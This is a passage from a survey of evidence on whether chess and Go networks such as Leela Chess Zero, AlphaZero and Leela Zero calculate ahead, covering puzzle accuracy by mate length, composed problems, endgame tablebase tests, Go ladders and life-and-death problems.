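Published puzzle results for networks built to play chess go back further, but most are broken down by rating. Ruoss and colleagues tested their transformers and several other systems on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, scoring the whole line. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in their training data. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and their smallest, with 9 million, solved 88.9%. The table gives their results for the two self-play programs.

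| Whole-line accuracy (%) | Policy head alone | Value head on every legal move | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1 | 82.0 | 95.6 |
| Leela, T82 network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 99.6 |

Searching with 400 visits removes nearly all of Leela's misses, so faulty puzzles cannot explain many of them. Switching from the policy head to the value head removes almost two-thirds. For AlphaZero, the same switch reduces the misses from 44 to 18 per 100 puzzles. In many of the puzzles that the policy head misses, the network therefore evaluates the position correctly once the right move has been played.

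Ruoss and colleagues also plotted accuracy against puzzle rating. Stockfish came first in every rating band, followed by Leela and AlphaZero with search, and their network nearly matched AlphaZero with search. A curve by rating is a limited guide to look-ahead, because a hard puzzle is not necessarily a long one.

In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero published a reply that tested its own networks on 1,000 puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Its latest networks did clearly better than the 270-million-parameter transformer when the value head was applied to every legal move. The policy head of its newest network, BT4, also beat that transformer. The developers estimated that choosing moves with the value head instead of the policy head typically adds about 150 Elo points in such tests.

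The comparison was rough, because the developers read the transformer's scores off the graph that Ruoss and colleagues had published instead of running the transformer on their own 1,000 puzzles. They also used a special "optimistic" version of BT4's policy head. The developers observed that two older networks, T2 and T80, shared an architecture, but T80 had gone through much more reinforcement learning and did considerably better on the hardest puzzles. So accuracy on hard puzzles can differ a great deal between networks with the same number of layers.

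Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) ran a larger test in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, using BT4's ordinary policy head on 100,000 puzzles drawn at random from Lichess and another 20,000 rated 2400 or higher. They identify BT4 as the Chessformer network that Monroe and colleagues rated at 2374 for policy-only play. BT4 completed 93.85% of the random puzzles (95% interval ±0.15 points) and 60.01% of the hard ones (±0.68 points). It also completed 93.5% of the 10,000 puzzles of Ruoss and colleagues, almost five points more than the T82 policy head and about two points less than the 270-million-parameter transformer.

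BT4 chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the 231,739 positions in the random puzzles where the solver has to move, an accuracy of 97.0% per move. If its misses were independent, an average of 2.3 moves per puzzle would give a whole-line accuracy of about 93.3%, close to the measured 93.85%. The mean rating was 1429 for the puzzles it solved and 2190 for those it failed.

### Leela on mates in one to five

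Miłosz and colleagues also report the accuracy of BT4, a strong chess network, by distance to mate. They used 20,000 Lichess positions for each distance from one to four moves and 4,465 for mates in exactly five. A position counts as solved if each of the network's top choices preserves the forced mate, even when it differs from the recorded move.

| BT4 policy head | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
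|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-line accuracy (%) | 99.94 | 98.82 | 92.58 | 77.16 | 58.01 |
| Accuracy per move (%) | 99.9 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| Implied first-move accuracy (%) | 99.9 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| Probability of the whole solution | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.615 | 0.344 | 0.161 |
| Implied first-move probability | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The network's accuracy per move falls from nearly 100% to 90% as the mates get longer, so errors compounding at a constant rate cannot explain the drop in completed mates. If the network kept the 99.4% accuracy per move it has on mates in two, it would complete 97% of the mates in five, but it completes only 58%.

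Dividing the network's accuracy on whole lines of one length by its accuracy on lines one move shorter gives an implied first-move accuracy. After a correct first move in a mate in five, a mate in four remains. The network solves 77.16% of mates in four and 58.01% of mates in five, so its implied first-move accuracy on mates in five is 75.2%. This estimate assumes that the remaining mates are as hard as other mates in four and that success on the first move is independent of success on the rest. If misses cluster in hard positions, the true first-move accuracy is lower than 75%. It is at least 58%, since every completed solution begins with a correct first move.

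The last two rows of the table use the policy head's move probabilities. Miłosz and colleagues calculate how likely the network would be to produce the whole solution if it sampled each move from these probabilities, and they take the geometric mean over the positions. Dividing each figure by the one before it estimates the probability of the first move, which drops from 0.92 for mates in one to 0.47 for mates in five. The estimate assumes only that the mates remaining after the first move are typical of mates of that length, because the logarithms of the probabilities along a line add up.

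The decline is slow at first and then fast. If each added move reduced first-move accuracy as little as the step from one move to two, the network would complete about 90% of the mates in five. A constant error rate per step therefore doesn't fit, although it was consistent with the noisier data from the video model. Horizons that vary between positions would fit, if most of them extend past a mate in two and few past a mate in five. A steady weakening of the signal for the right move would also fit. In a mate in three, the probability on the right first move has already fallen to about 0.75, but that move still ranks first about 94% of the time. Accuracy starts to fall quickly only when the signal is so weak that another move often gets a higher probability.

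Part of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to look-ahead. A player with a mate in five often has other ways to win, such as taking the queen, and a move that gives up the forced mate is marked wrong even if it leaves a winning position. Leela's value head estimates only the result, so it does not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. The longer mates may also be harder for other reasons, and Miłosz and colleagues do not adjust for rating.

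They do not report first-move accuracy by length either, or group the puzzles by required search depth. The most detailed evidence on those two measures comes from the image and video models, which are much weaker at chess. BT4 completes 77% of the mates in four, whereas the video model finds only 64% of the first moves in mates of four or more. The image model's first-move accuracy, with full sampling, rose from 39.9% to 56.0% when Razlighi and colleagues tripled its training set to three million puzzles. Many of its misses, at every length, therefore reflect gaps in what it had learned about chess. Another network that reads pictures of the board did better once it had an output designed for chess moves, reaching 78.5% after eight passes over one million puzzles. A curve from the image or video model may thus differ in shape from the one BT4 would produce on the same 10,000 puzzles.

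In 71% of the positions from the 100,000 random puzzles where BT4 chose the wrong move, the right move was its second choice, and in fewer than 3% it was sixth or lower. Miłosz and colleagues describe one miss in a puzzle rated only 1326, where a queen sacrifice begins a mate in three. The policy head ranked the sacrifice third, but the value head rated the resulting position at 100% for the side that sacrificed, and every alternative the researchers examined at 62% or less. In another missed puzzle, the win begins with a knight sacrifice. Even after that move was played, the value head rated the position at only 3%, below the 6–7% it gave to the other candidate moves.

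## Composed mates and solved chess endgames

Leela's accuracy on Lichess mates falls with every added move, but two other tests showed no steady decline. One used chess problems that people had composed, and the other used endgames that computers have solved completely.

### Composed problems

Lichess puzzles come from real games, so they resemble the positions Leela trained on. The composer of a chess problem instead arranges the pieces to make the solution surprising and hard to guess. In the LessWrong post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the pseudonymous researcher p.b. (2024) used such problems to question whether Leela looks ahead at all.

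The post was p.b.'s response to Jenner and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead. In p.b.'s view, that evidence fits equally well with a network that has learned multi-move patterns, which take into account the squares that pieces will need to reach later in the line. The two explanations predict different results in unfamiliar positions, because an algorithm for calculating moves should still work there, while a pattern recogniser needs many examples of a pattern to learn all the details that must hold.

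p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After removing those with invented rules and checking the rest with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 left, all with White to move and win. In many composed mates, White is so far ahead that almost any move wins, and the difficulty is finding the fastest mate. Leela was not trained to find fast wins, so p.b. kept just the 1,895 problems in which only one move wins. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

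Leela's policy head found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, and it did better on longer mates than on shorter ones. People and search programs usually find longer mates harder because they have to calculate further. The reversed trend suggested to p.b. that Leela was choosing moves by their general character.

The trend may also come from how people compose problems. As p.b. points out, short mates probably have stranger first moves, because the composer of a mate in two has little besides the first move to surprise the solver with. That move is often a quiet one with no obvious purpose. A longer problem can start more naturally, with the surprises coming later.

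This difference could hide a real loss of accuracy with length. For example, a network might find 80% of the natural first moves and 30% of the surprising ones in mates in two, but only 70% and 20% in mates in six. If 80% of the mates in two but only 40% of the mates in six began with a surprising move, its overall accuracy would still rise from 40% to 50%. The samples are also fairly small. If the 1,274 mates were spread evenly over eight lengths, each accuracy would have a 95% interval of about ±8 points.

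Composed problems also often use zugzwang, in which a player who would be safe if allowed to pass must make a damaging move. The solution may begin with a waiting move that threatens nothing. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela generally has trouble evaluating positions with zugzwang and waiting moves. In one of the paper's chess examples, the policy head preferred an inferior check, and a search of more than a million positions failed to find the winning sequence. Some of Leela's misses on short composed mates may reflect this weakness.

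### The value head's estimate

The policy head could choose the right first move even if the network hadn't found the mate, so p.b. looked at the value head. Jenner and colleagues note that both heads draw on the same main body of the network. If that body has computed a forced mate, the value head could in principle use the result and rate the position as a near-certain win for White.

The idea came from a thought experiment in which a researcher trains a network both to predict whether a position contains a forced mate and to choose the best move. The researcher removes one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data but leaves it in the move-choice data. A network that calculates can follow the moves it would choose to the end of the line and still predict the mate, whereas one that relies on patterns will play the right move but fail to predict the mate.

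In the composed mates that Leela solved, the value head estimated White's winning chances at about 40% on average, regardless of the length of the mate. In those it failed to solve, the average was about 30%. The correct figure was 100% in both groups. The estimates depended strongly on material. Even when Leela chose the correct first move, the average estimate was nearly zero if White was far behind in material.

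These averages allow a rough estimate of how often Leela found the mate. Suppose the value head gives a winning chance of 100% whenever the network has found the mate and otherwise averages 30%, as in the unsolved problems. The 40% average in the solved problems would then mean that Leela had found the mate in about one in seven of them. This estimate could be too high, because the solved problems may simply have been better positions for White. It could also be too low, because a weak signal for the right move might put that move first in the policy head's ranking without raising the winning chance to near 100%.

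In a Lichess puzzle that Sandmann and colleagues examined, the value head detected a forced mate only after the first move of the solution, a queen sacrifice that leads to a back-rank mate. Before the sacrifice, it estimated that the player to move had a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing. Immediately after the sacrifice, its estimate of that player's winning chance was 100%.

From these results, p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. p.b. also conceded that the data would fit a mixture, in which pattern recognition explains most of the skill and look-ahead occasionally helps. This weaker conclusion seems better supported. The averages make it unlikely that Leela regularly works out composed mates to the end, but they provide little evidence about partial look-ahead or easier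 positions.

### Jenner's reply

Erik Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck. A network can rate a winning move highly without computing why it wins. In such cases, there is no reason to expect the value head to recognise the mate, and the result would be weak evidence about positions in which Leela does look ahead.

Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network, LD2, to try to exclude lucky solutions from their own puzzles. They kept a puzzle only if LD2 gave the right first move a probability below 5% and Leela gave it more than 50%. The remaining puzzles contained many sacrifices and other hard-to-guess moves.

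Jenner also made predictions about p.b.'s problems:

- LD2 would give the right first move a substantial probability.
- Leela would be much less confident than on the filtered puzzles.
- Leela would often go wrong later in a solution after getting the first move right.
- The interpretability experiments would show smaller effects.

He offered to test these predictions if p.b. shared the problems.

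The author had considered filtering puzzles with a weaker network but expected an objection. If a researcher selects puzzles that a weak transformer fails, and a stronger transformer also fails many of them, critics can say the selection was adversarial. The result would show that similar networks share weaknesses, not that the stronger one cannot calculate.

Both points are sound, but they concern different uses of the filter. Selecting puzzles that LD2 misses would make Leela's overall accuracy a poor guide to its general ability. But in a comparison between lengths, the selection would apply to short and long mates alike, and it would remove many of the longer mates that a natural first move may have made easier. The comparison would have to drop the second condition, that Leela be confident of the right move, because it guarantees that Leela solves every puzzle.

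The two researchers disagreed less about Leela than the title of the post suggests. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He objected to ruling out a larger role on the basis of such hard problems. By "search", p.b. meant deliberately examining possible outcomes, which is a stricter standard than look-ahead. According to p.b., a network that had learned to do this should at some point need less stored knowledge, and Leela showed no sign of that.

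Training on more unusual positions might improve a network's accuracy on composed problems without changing how far it can calculate. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes one difficult puzzle in which AlphaZero chose a wrong move partway through the solution, and its value head rated every legal move there as winning. A version that had trained on puzzles chose the right move and evaluated the position correctly. The solution was the same length for both versions, so unfamiliarity probably caused the original error, although a single puzzle cannot show how common this is.

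### Testing against perfect play

*Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs often build endgame tablebases, which are databases of solved positions, by retrograde analysis, working backwards from the end of the game. The program first finds all the checkmates. It then finds the positions from which a player can reach one of them, then those in which every move lets the opponent reach one, and continues until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws.

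Haque and colleagues compared Leela's moves with these perfect results. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) had applied the same definition to human players. Under this definition, a slow win is as good as a fast one, which suits Leela better than the usual mating problem. The researchers tested every position in which the choice of move could affect the result, counting mirror images as one position.

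The strong network was the best of Leela's T60 series up to May 2021. Without search, it made no mistakes in king and queen against king or king and rook against king, and only five in 8,596 positions of king and pawn against king. The table gives the results for four-piece endgames, where each side has a king and the piece shown.

| Endgame | Positions tested | Mistakes by raw network | Raw error rate (%) | Mistakes with 400 visits |
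|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 0.44 | 423 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 0.25 | 46 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 0.24 | 196 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 0.15 | 36 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 0.14 | 13 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0.01 | 0 |

A small search removes about 99% of the mistakes. Training also greatly reduces them. Without search, an early network from the same series, trained for only 60 updates from random play, made 141,104 mistakes with queen against rook, 35 times as many as the strong network. With a search of 400 visits, it made 3,750, slightly fewer than the strong network made without search.

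### Errors by decision depth

Haque and colleagues then grouped the positions by decision depth, the number of plies to mate that separates a right move from a wrong one. With queen against rook, the raw network made mistakes at both low and high depths, and its error rate did not rise steadily with depth. The rate was higher at depths with few positions, even when these were only a few plies from mate. The other four-piece endgames showed a similar pattern.

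An example is the queen endgame described earlier, in which the policy head slightly preferred a drawing move to a winning one. Haque, whose master's thesis describes the experiments more fully, puts the position's decision depth at five, so the winning side had a mate in three. Both queen moves give check from a distance, and only a short calculation shows which one wins.

With 400 visits, mistakes in the queen-against-rook endgame occurred only at higher depths. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) on the group's work, reports that even a small search removed all errors at depths below 35. Haque's thesis notes that a few shallow errors remained in the queen-against-queen and pawn-against-queen endgames. At the depths where errors remained, their rate had no simple relation to depth or to the number of positions.

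The contrast makes sense given how the two players choose moves. A search can follow a short line to mate and correct the network's mistake, even in a position unfamiliar to the network. In a long line, the search often has to stop before the result is clear and rely on the value head. The raw network cannot check a short line this way, so it can choose the wrong move in an unfamiliar position even when mate is close.

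These results are evidence against length being the main cause of the raw network's mistakes in endgames. If the network had a fixed horizon, or a constant chance of error at each step of calculation, short lines should be the easiest at every level of rarity. The thesis concludes that the raw network's accuracy is more closely related to the number of positions at a given depth than to the depth itself.

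It is less clear why rare depths are harder. A lack of training examples is a plausible explanation, but it is untested. Haque and colleagues measured rarity by counting positions in the tablebase and left a count of Leela's self-play training data to future work. The two counts can differ greatly, because good play leads to some endgame positions far more often than others.

Rare positions may also be exceptions to rules that usually work. A queen normally beats a rook, and only about 5% of the tested positions in that endgame are draws. The raw network's error rate was 2.01% in the draws and 0.15% in the wins, so the draws account for about 43% of its mistakes. A network that has learned that the queen usually wins could misplay the drawn positions even if it had seen a fair number of them.

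Small samples alone cannot explain why error rates are higher overall at rare depths. At a depth with 400 positions, one mistake gives an error rate of 0.25% and two give 0.5%, so the measured rates vary a good deal by chance. But chance should push some of them below the average as well as above it.

### Depth without calculation

A position can be far from mate without requiring a long calculation. With king and rook against king, many moves keep the win, and a player mainly has to avoid losing the rook or giving stalemate. The raw network's perfect score in that endgame therefore does not show that it calculated any of the mates. It could have earned that score without making progress toward mate, because every move that keeps the win counts as correct.

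Stored knowledge can also replace calculation. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks of limited depth for two simple endgames, king and rook against king and king and queen against king. A network whose weights store the distance to mate for every position plays both endgames perfectly. A network that uses rules derived by hand can force mate against every defence from only 8.66% of the rook positions and 29.16% of the queen positions. Leela learned from games and had no such table, but it may have learned many partial rules that work at any distance from mate.

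Even when a line needs calculation, the decisive event can come long before mate. In one pawn endgame from the thesis, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. The right move is to advance the pawn to d4. Both pawns then promote, and a series of checks wins Black's new queen on the 17th ply. The decision depth is 33 because White still has to mate with the remaining queen. Haque found that the policy head ranked the right move first by a narrow margin, 35.6% to 34.8%, while the search chose a drawing king move until it had made more than 2,000 visits. A margin this small could easily be luck, so the network may not have calculated the line at all.

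### Five pieces

Haque repeated the experiment with king, queen and rook against king and queen, an endgame in which the longest win takes 131 plies. A random sample of 1% of the positions gave 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws in which a mistake was possible.

| Error rate (%) | Raw network | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning positions | 1.14 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.011 |
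| Drawn positions | 5.19 | 0.297 | 0.170 | 0.105 |
| All positions | 1.86 | 0.086 | 0.052 | 0.028 |

The raw network's overall error rate was eight times its 0.23% average for the four-piece endgames. Some of that increase may be specific to this endgame, which Haque chose partly because its wide range of depths includes positions that are difficult for people. Much as before, the raw network made more mistakes at depths with few positions, whether shallow or deep, while the search tended to make more at greater depths.

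The raw network also chose a winning move in the position with the 131-ply win. White's king is in check and has four legal moves, of which two win, one draws and one loses. The policy head gave the highest probability to one of the winning moves, but a random choice would also have kept the win half the time. The value head rated the same move highest, which makes luck less likely, but the network may have chosen it only because it puts the king on a safer square.

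### Later networks

T60 is a convolutional network from 2021. Leela's newer transformers are much stronger without search, but no published test appears to measure how their endgame mistakes vary with decision depth. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, reports the BT4 transformer's results by length only for Lichess mates in one to five.

In the closest follow-up, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested version 0.29 of the Leela program on 17 endgames. They set Leela to a rating of 2850 to match Stockfish, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest later networks can do. Without search, Leela's network made 173 mistakes with king and queen against king, an endgame in which the 2021 network made none.

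Sadmine and colleagues grouped the mistakes by whether the position was a win or a draw, not by depth. With queen against rook, where draws are again about 5% of the positions, the raw network's error rate was 4.6% in draws and 0.8% in wins. With queen and rook against pawn, where draws are about 3%, the rates were 3.4% and 1.1%. In most of the endgames where draws are more common, the two rates were closer together or the error rate was higher in wins. Rook against pawn is an exception, with error rates of 3.1% in draws and 1.2% in wins although about a quarter of the positions are draws. The rarer result is therefore often harder to preserve, but other factors matter too.

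The researchers also looked at winning positions in which the stronger side was attacking the opponent's last pawn. With rook against pawn, their counts imply an error rate of about 0.1% when the pawn was under attack and 1.6% when it was safe. With queen and rook against pawn, the rates were about 1.0% and 1.3%, so the attack helped very little, even though White was further ahead. In about 5,400 positions of that endgame, the raw network threw away the win while attacking Black's only pawn. Taking the pawn is not always right, since it may cause stalemate or lose a piece, but few of these positions can have required a long calculation. Such one-sided endgames may be rare in self-play between strong opponents, which would give the network little training in finishing them.

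## Ladders, life and death, and solved endgames in Go

A ladder in Go is a forced line in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and each step of the chase repeats the one before. A researcher can therefore make the line longer without changing much else about it. In chess, longer lines usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too.

### How a ladder works

In a ladder, the attacker keeps cutting a group down to one liberty (an empty point next to the group), and the defender keeps extending the group to get a second. The example below is part of a position from *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread started by the amateur player xela. Black has a stone on F4, White has stones on E4, E5 and F3, and it is White's turn.

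1. White plays G4, which leaves the black stone one liberty, F5.
2. Black extends to F5. The two black stones now have two liberties, F6 and G5.
3. White plays F6, which leaves only G5.
4. Black extends to G5 and has two liberties again, G6 and H5.
5. White plays H5, which leaves only G6.
6. Black extends to G6 and has two liberties, G7 and H6.

The front of the black chain now looks as it did after the second ply, but one column further right and one row higher. The pattern repeats every four plies. White has to attack from the correct side each time. If White played G5 at the third ply, Black would extend to F6, have three liberties and escape.

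In xela's first test position, White also has stones on P17 and R16, near the upper right corner. The chase reaches that corner, and White captures the whole chain on the 45th ply. In the second position, Black has stones on Q16 and R17 instead. The first 41 plies can be the same, but on the 42nd Black connects the chain to the stone on Q16, which Go players call a ladder breaker, and the chain then has four liberties. Because of the ladder breaker, White's first move, G4, is a mistake in this position, though it is the only good move in the first.

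Ladders isolate the effect of length unusually well because every step is forced, the steps are alike, and a distant stone, the ladder breaker, decides the result. A researcher could move the breaker further away, adding four plies for each diagonal step, and compare boards that are identical except for that stone.

However, a player can judge a simple ladder without reading it move by move, by following the diagonal to see which stone it meets first. The pawn race described earlier has a similar shortcut. A network that gets a long ladder right must have connected its two ends, but it need not have represented the moves in between.

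### Seven Leela Zero networks on two ladders

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that copies the design of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Its networks receive the stone positions from the last eight turns and the colour of the player to move, but no information about ladders. They consist of residual blocks, each applying two convolutions and adding the result to its input.

The thread lists the policy head probabilities of seven of these networks, from different stages of the project. The last column is for the position after White has started the working ladder, where extending to F5 is a bad mistake for Black.

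| Network | Residual blocks | White starts a working ladder (%) | White starts a broken ladder (%) | Black runs from a working ladder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28 | 29 | 60 |
| 57 | 5 | 54 | 57 | 31 |
| 91 | 6 | 53 | 54 | 59 |
| 116 | 10 | 50 | 47 | 19 |
| 157 | 15 | 88 | 93 | 1 |
| 173 | 20 | 78 | 82 | 5 |
| 258 | 40 | 97 | 3 | not given |

The first six networks gave White's first move almost the same probability whether the ladder worked or not. Networks 157 and 173 had learned that starting a ladder is usually good and that running from one is usually bad, but their policy heads had not learned to take the far corner into account. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions, and it did so almost perfectly.

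The distance information can travel through the smaller networks does not alone explain their failure. Each convolution carries information one point in every direction, so a residual block, which has two convolutions, carries it two points. The breaker on Q16 is 12 rows above G4, so six blocks are enough to connect them. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks had more than enough blocks but still treated the two ladders alike. The 40-block network also came from a later stage of self-play training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its size from that of the training.

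The three middle-sized networks all still chose the broken ladder after searching up to 2,000 positions. Network 116 followed the chase for 21 plies in one line of its search. Black was then still 21 plies from escaping, although the breaker was only seven rows from the front of the chain. The value head rated White's winning chances at 79%, and the search stopped exploring that line. The networks with five or six blocks chose other moves for White because their searches spent more visits on the ladder and found that it failed.

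A network can also misjudge the end of a ladder. In one line, network 91 reached a position where Black had just played elsewhere and White could capture all 22 stones in the chain with the next move. The value head still gave Black a 69% chance of winning, then gave White 100% once the capturing move was on the board. The line had only one ply left, so its length cannot explain the error. Such positions must be rare in training, since a competent player gives up a losing ladder long before the chain reaches 22 stones.

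These results come from a single pair of boards, and the stones in the other corners also differ in colour, so the 40-block network might have learned a cruder rule, such as preferring the ladder when the upper right corner is white. Another forum member suggested moving the breaker left one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder, to see how sharply the network's preference changes.

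### How the largest network judges a ladder

Haoxing Du tested a 40-block Leela Zero network on a larger set of ladders for *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023). The set contained 50 pairs of boards, one with a single stone as a breaker and one without, and the locations of the ladder and breaker varied. The policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du does not report how often the move ranked first, so these figures do not translate directly into accuracy.

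Du used activation patching to find where the network computes this evaluation. This method runs the network on one board but replaces some of its internal values with those from another. If the inserted values carry the relevant information, the output changes to match the second board's output. Du ran the network on boards without a breaker and inserted values from the matching boards with one.

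Each block of the network has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the effect of adding a breaker, while replacing the next most important channel produced 15.7%. The judgement also formed about as early as possible. In Du's main example, information from the breaker takes at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and by then channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

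This speed is hard to explain if the network calculates the ladder one move at a time. Each diagonal step of the ladder takes four plies, and a block can carry information two diagonal steps, or eight plies. If the breaker was seven or eight steps away, the network judged a line of about 30 plies within its first five blocks.

Channel 118 seems to record whether a stone lies on the relevant diagonal, rather than the moves of the ladder. When Du shifted a black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy head's output changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. Other parts of the network apparently determine whether there is a ladder that the stone would affect. A human player would also check the diagonal as a shortcut. The network has a separate mechanism for each of the four directions in which a ladder can run, whereas a general method of reading moves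 would work in all of them.

Du's account of the mechanism is incomplete. The components that Du found important for forming the signal in channel 118 reproduced only about 40% of that channel's effect. The boards also contained only the simplest type of ladder breaker, and more complicated ones might require actual reading.

Du does not test length directly, but does remark on how much of the ladder is already on the board at the start. The final set used only two starting lengths, because the network was much less accurate on both shorter and longer starts. Du attributes the failure on longer starts to training, since players almost never play ladders out. If the number of remaining moves were the main problem, longer starts should generally be easier, because they leave fewer moves to play.

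xela's tests found a related bias. Even when a network gave a low probability to Black's first move to run, it often ranked each further extension first once Black had started. xela suggests that this happens because strong networks rarely run from working ladders in self-play, so when a half-finished ladder appears in the training data, running was usually right. A test of part-played ladders would therefore measure this expectation as well as the ability to detect the breaker.

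### Earlier tests and a network with attention

Self-play programs had a reputation for weakness at ladders well before these studies. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero's developers observed that their program learned ladders very late in training. Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, came with a test suite of difficult ladders. Facebook AI (2019) suggested that such programs learn ladders by brute force, learning each additional length separately. If so, accuracy should fall for lengths that are rare in training, even though all ladders follow the same rule.

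Researchers used 100 ladder scenarios to track ELF OpenGo's play during training, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*. Its play generally improved while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, stayed fixed. It got worse each time the rate was reduced, then recovered. The program still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits reduced them but did not eliminate them. These results are for the network with search, so they give little indication of its accuracy without search. The passage also does not break the results down by ladder length.

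In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different architecture makes ladders easier for a network. They trained two networks of ten blocks to predict the moves in a million games between strong amateurs. One had only residual blocks. The other, ResTNet, had three transformer blocks, whose attention lets each point on the board use information directly from every other point.

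The researchers then froze both networks and trained a small added output on each to predict whether the defender in a ladder would escape. This technique, called probing, tests whether a network's internal values contain specific information. The ladders came from human games, with equal numbers of escapes and captures. On 166,500 test positions, the probe was right 59.15% of the time for the residual network and 80.01% for ResTNet.

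The probe's output ranged from −1 for capture to 1 for escape, and Ju and colleagues counted any value between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, so the score reflects confidence as well as accuracy. A probe with no useful information would probably stay near zero and score far below 50%, which makes the residual network's 59% a better result than it would be if guessing scored 50%. The score measures what a probe can extract, so it does not show whether the network uses the information when it chooses a move.

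Ten residual blocks can carry information 20 points, enough to cross the whole board, so the residual network was deep enough to connect the ends of a ladder. Attention apparently makes the connection easier to learn. ResTNet also judged cyclic groups better, and it won 60.9% of its games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the residual network. Ju and colleagues do not report accuracy by ladder length, so the gain on ladders could come from only the long ones or from all of them.

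### The ladder results that KataGo receives

Raw KataGo networks are less suitable for this kind of test, because KataGo's code works out ladders separately and gives the results to the network. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, lists 18 input planes, each of which holds a yes or no for every point on the board. Four of them concern ladders:

- Three planes mark stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, for the current position and for those one and two turns earlier.
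- One plane marks moves that would catch the opponent's stones in a ladder.

Three more planes mark stones whose groups have one, two or three liberties. A KataGo network that starts a working ladder may therefore have only learned to follow an input that indicates the move. Du chose Leela Zero partly for this reason.

A case from the forum shows how much a network's inputs can matter. Another member, ez4u, took xela's working ladder and added a ladder breaker for Black at P15. White replied nearby but didn't repair the ladder, so Black could escape. Leela Zero's network 266 rated the escape so low that a search of 1.3 million positions tried it only three times. After ez4u played the escape, White's estimated winning chances fell within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position correctly in 252 visits.

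Wu also trained a version of KataGo without the Go-specific inputs and without two minor adjustments to how the program passes. After about two days, it was 161 Elo points weaker than the full version, which needed only about two-thirds as much training to reach the weaker version's strength. Wu removed all of these features at once, so the result does not show how much the ladder inputs contribute.

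KataGo's ladder inputs cover only ladders that are possible in the current position or were possible in the previous two. They do not mark a ladder that would arise only after several preparatory moves, so the network has to anticipate it. Such problems could test KataGo's own reading, if the researcher checks that no ladder plane reveals the first move.

### Life-and-death problems

Most capturing problems in Go are less regular than a ladder. Many depend on eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. Suppose Black has stones on A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1 in the bottom left corner, and White surrounds them. The black group encloses three empty points, A1, B1 and C1. If Black plays B1, the group has two separate eyes, on A1 and C1. White cannot capture it, because a white stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye stays open. If White plays B1 first,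 Black can no longer make two eyes, and White can eventually capture the group.

In a life-and-death problem, the player must work out whether a group can be saved or captured in this way. The corner problem takes one move. Harder problems can take many moves, some of which may be sacrifices or quiet preparations, so longer problems often differ from shorter ones in kind as well as length.

In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a program that proves the answers to such problems. It combines a small network of five residual blocks with a search that identifies which part of the board matters. The researchers trained the network by self-play, starting from 2,946 problems in one book, and tested the program on 106 problems from another, Cho Chikun's *Life and Death Dictionary*. One version solved 68 of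 them within five minutes, during which it typically searched about 200,000 positions. Another version, which stored the local patterns it had proved and reused them elsewhere, solved 83.

Those totals measure the network and the search together, but Shih and colleagues also report some of the network's own judgements. They discuss seven solved problems, which an amateur 6-dan player selected for their interesting features. In four of these, the raw network misjudged at least one position:

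- In one problem, the value head was wrong after the first and second moves of the solution and right from the third move on.
- In another, it rated a position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, although Black could save the group.
- In a third, the solution starts by sacrificing three stones in the corner. The policy head ranked the right first move second, with a probability of 0.11. After that move, the value head rated the position at 0.99 for Black, although White was winning. The search eventually changed this to −0.95.
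- At the fifth move of a fourth problem, the policy head gave 0.24 to a move that works but makes the solution longer, and 0.13 to the best move. One version of the program then spent about 300,000 visits on the longer line.

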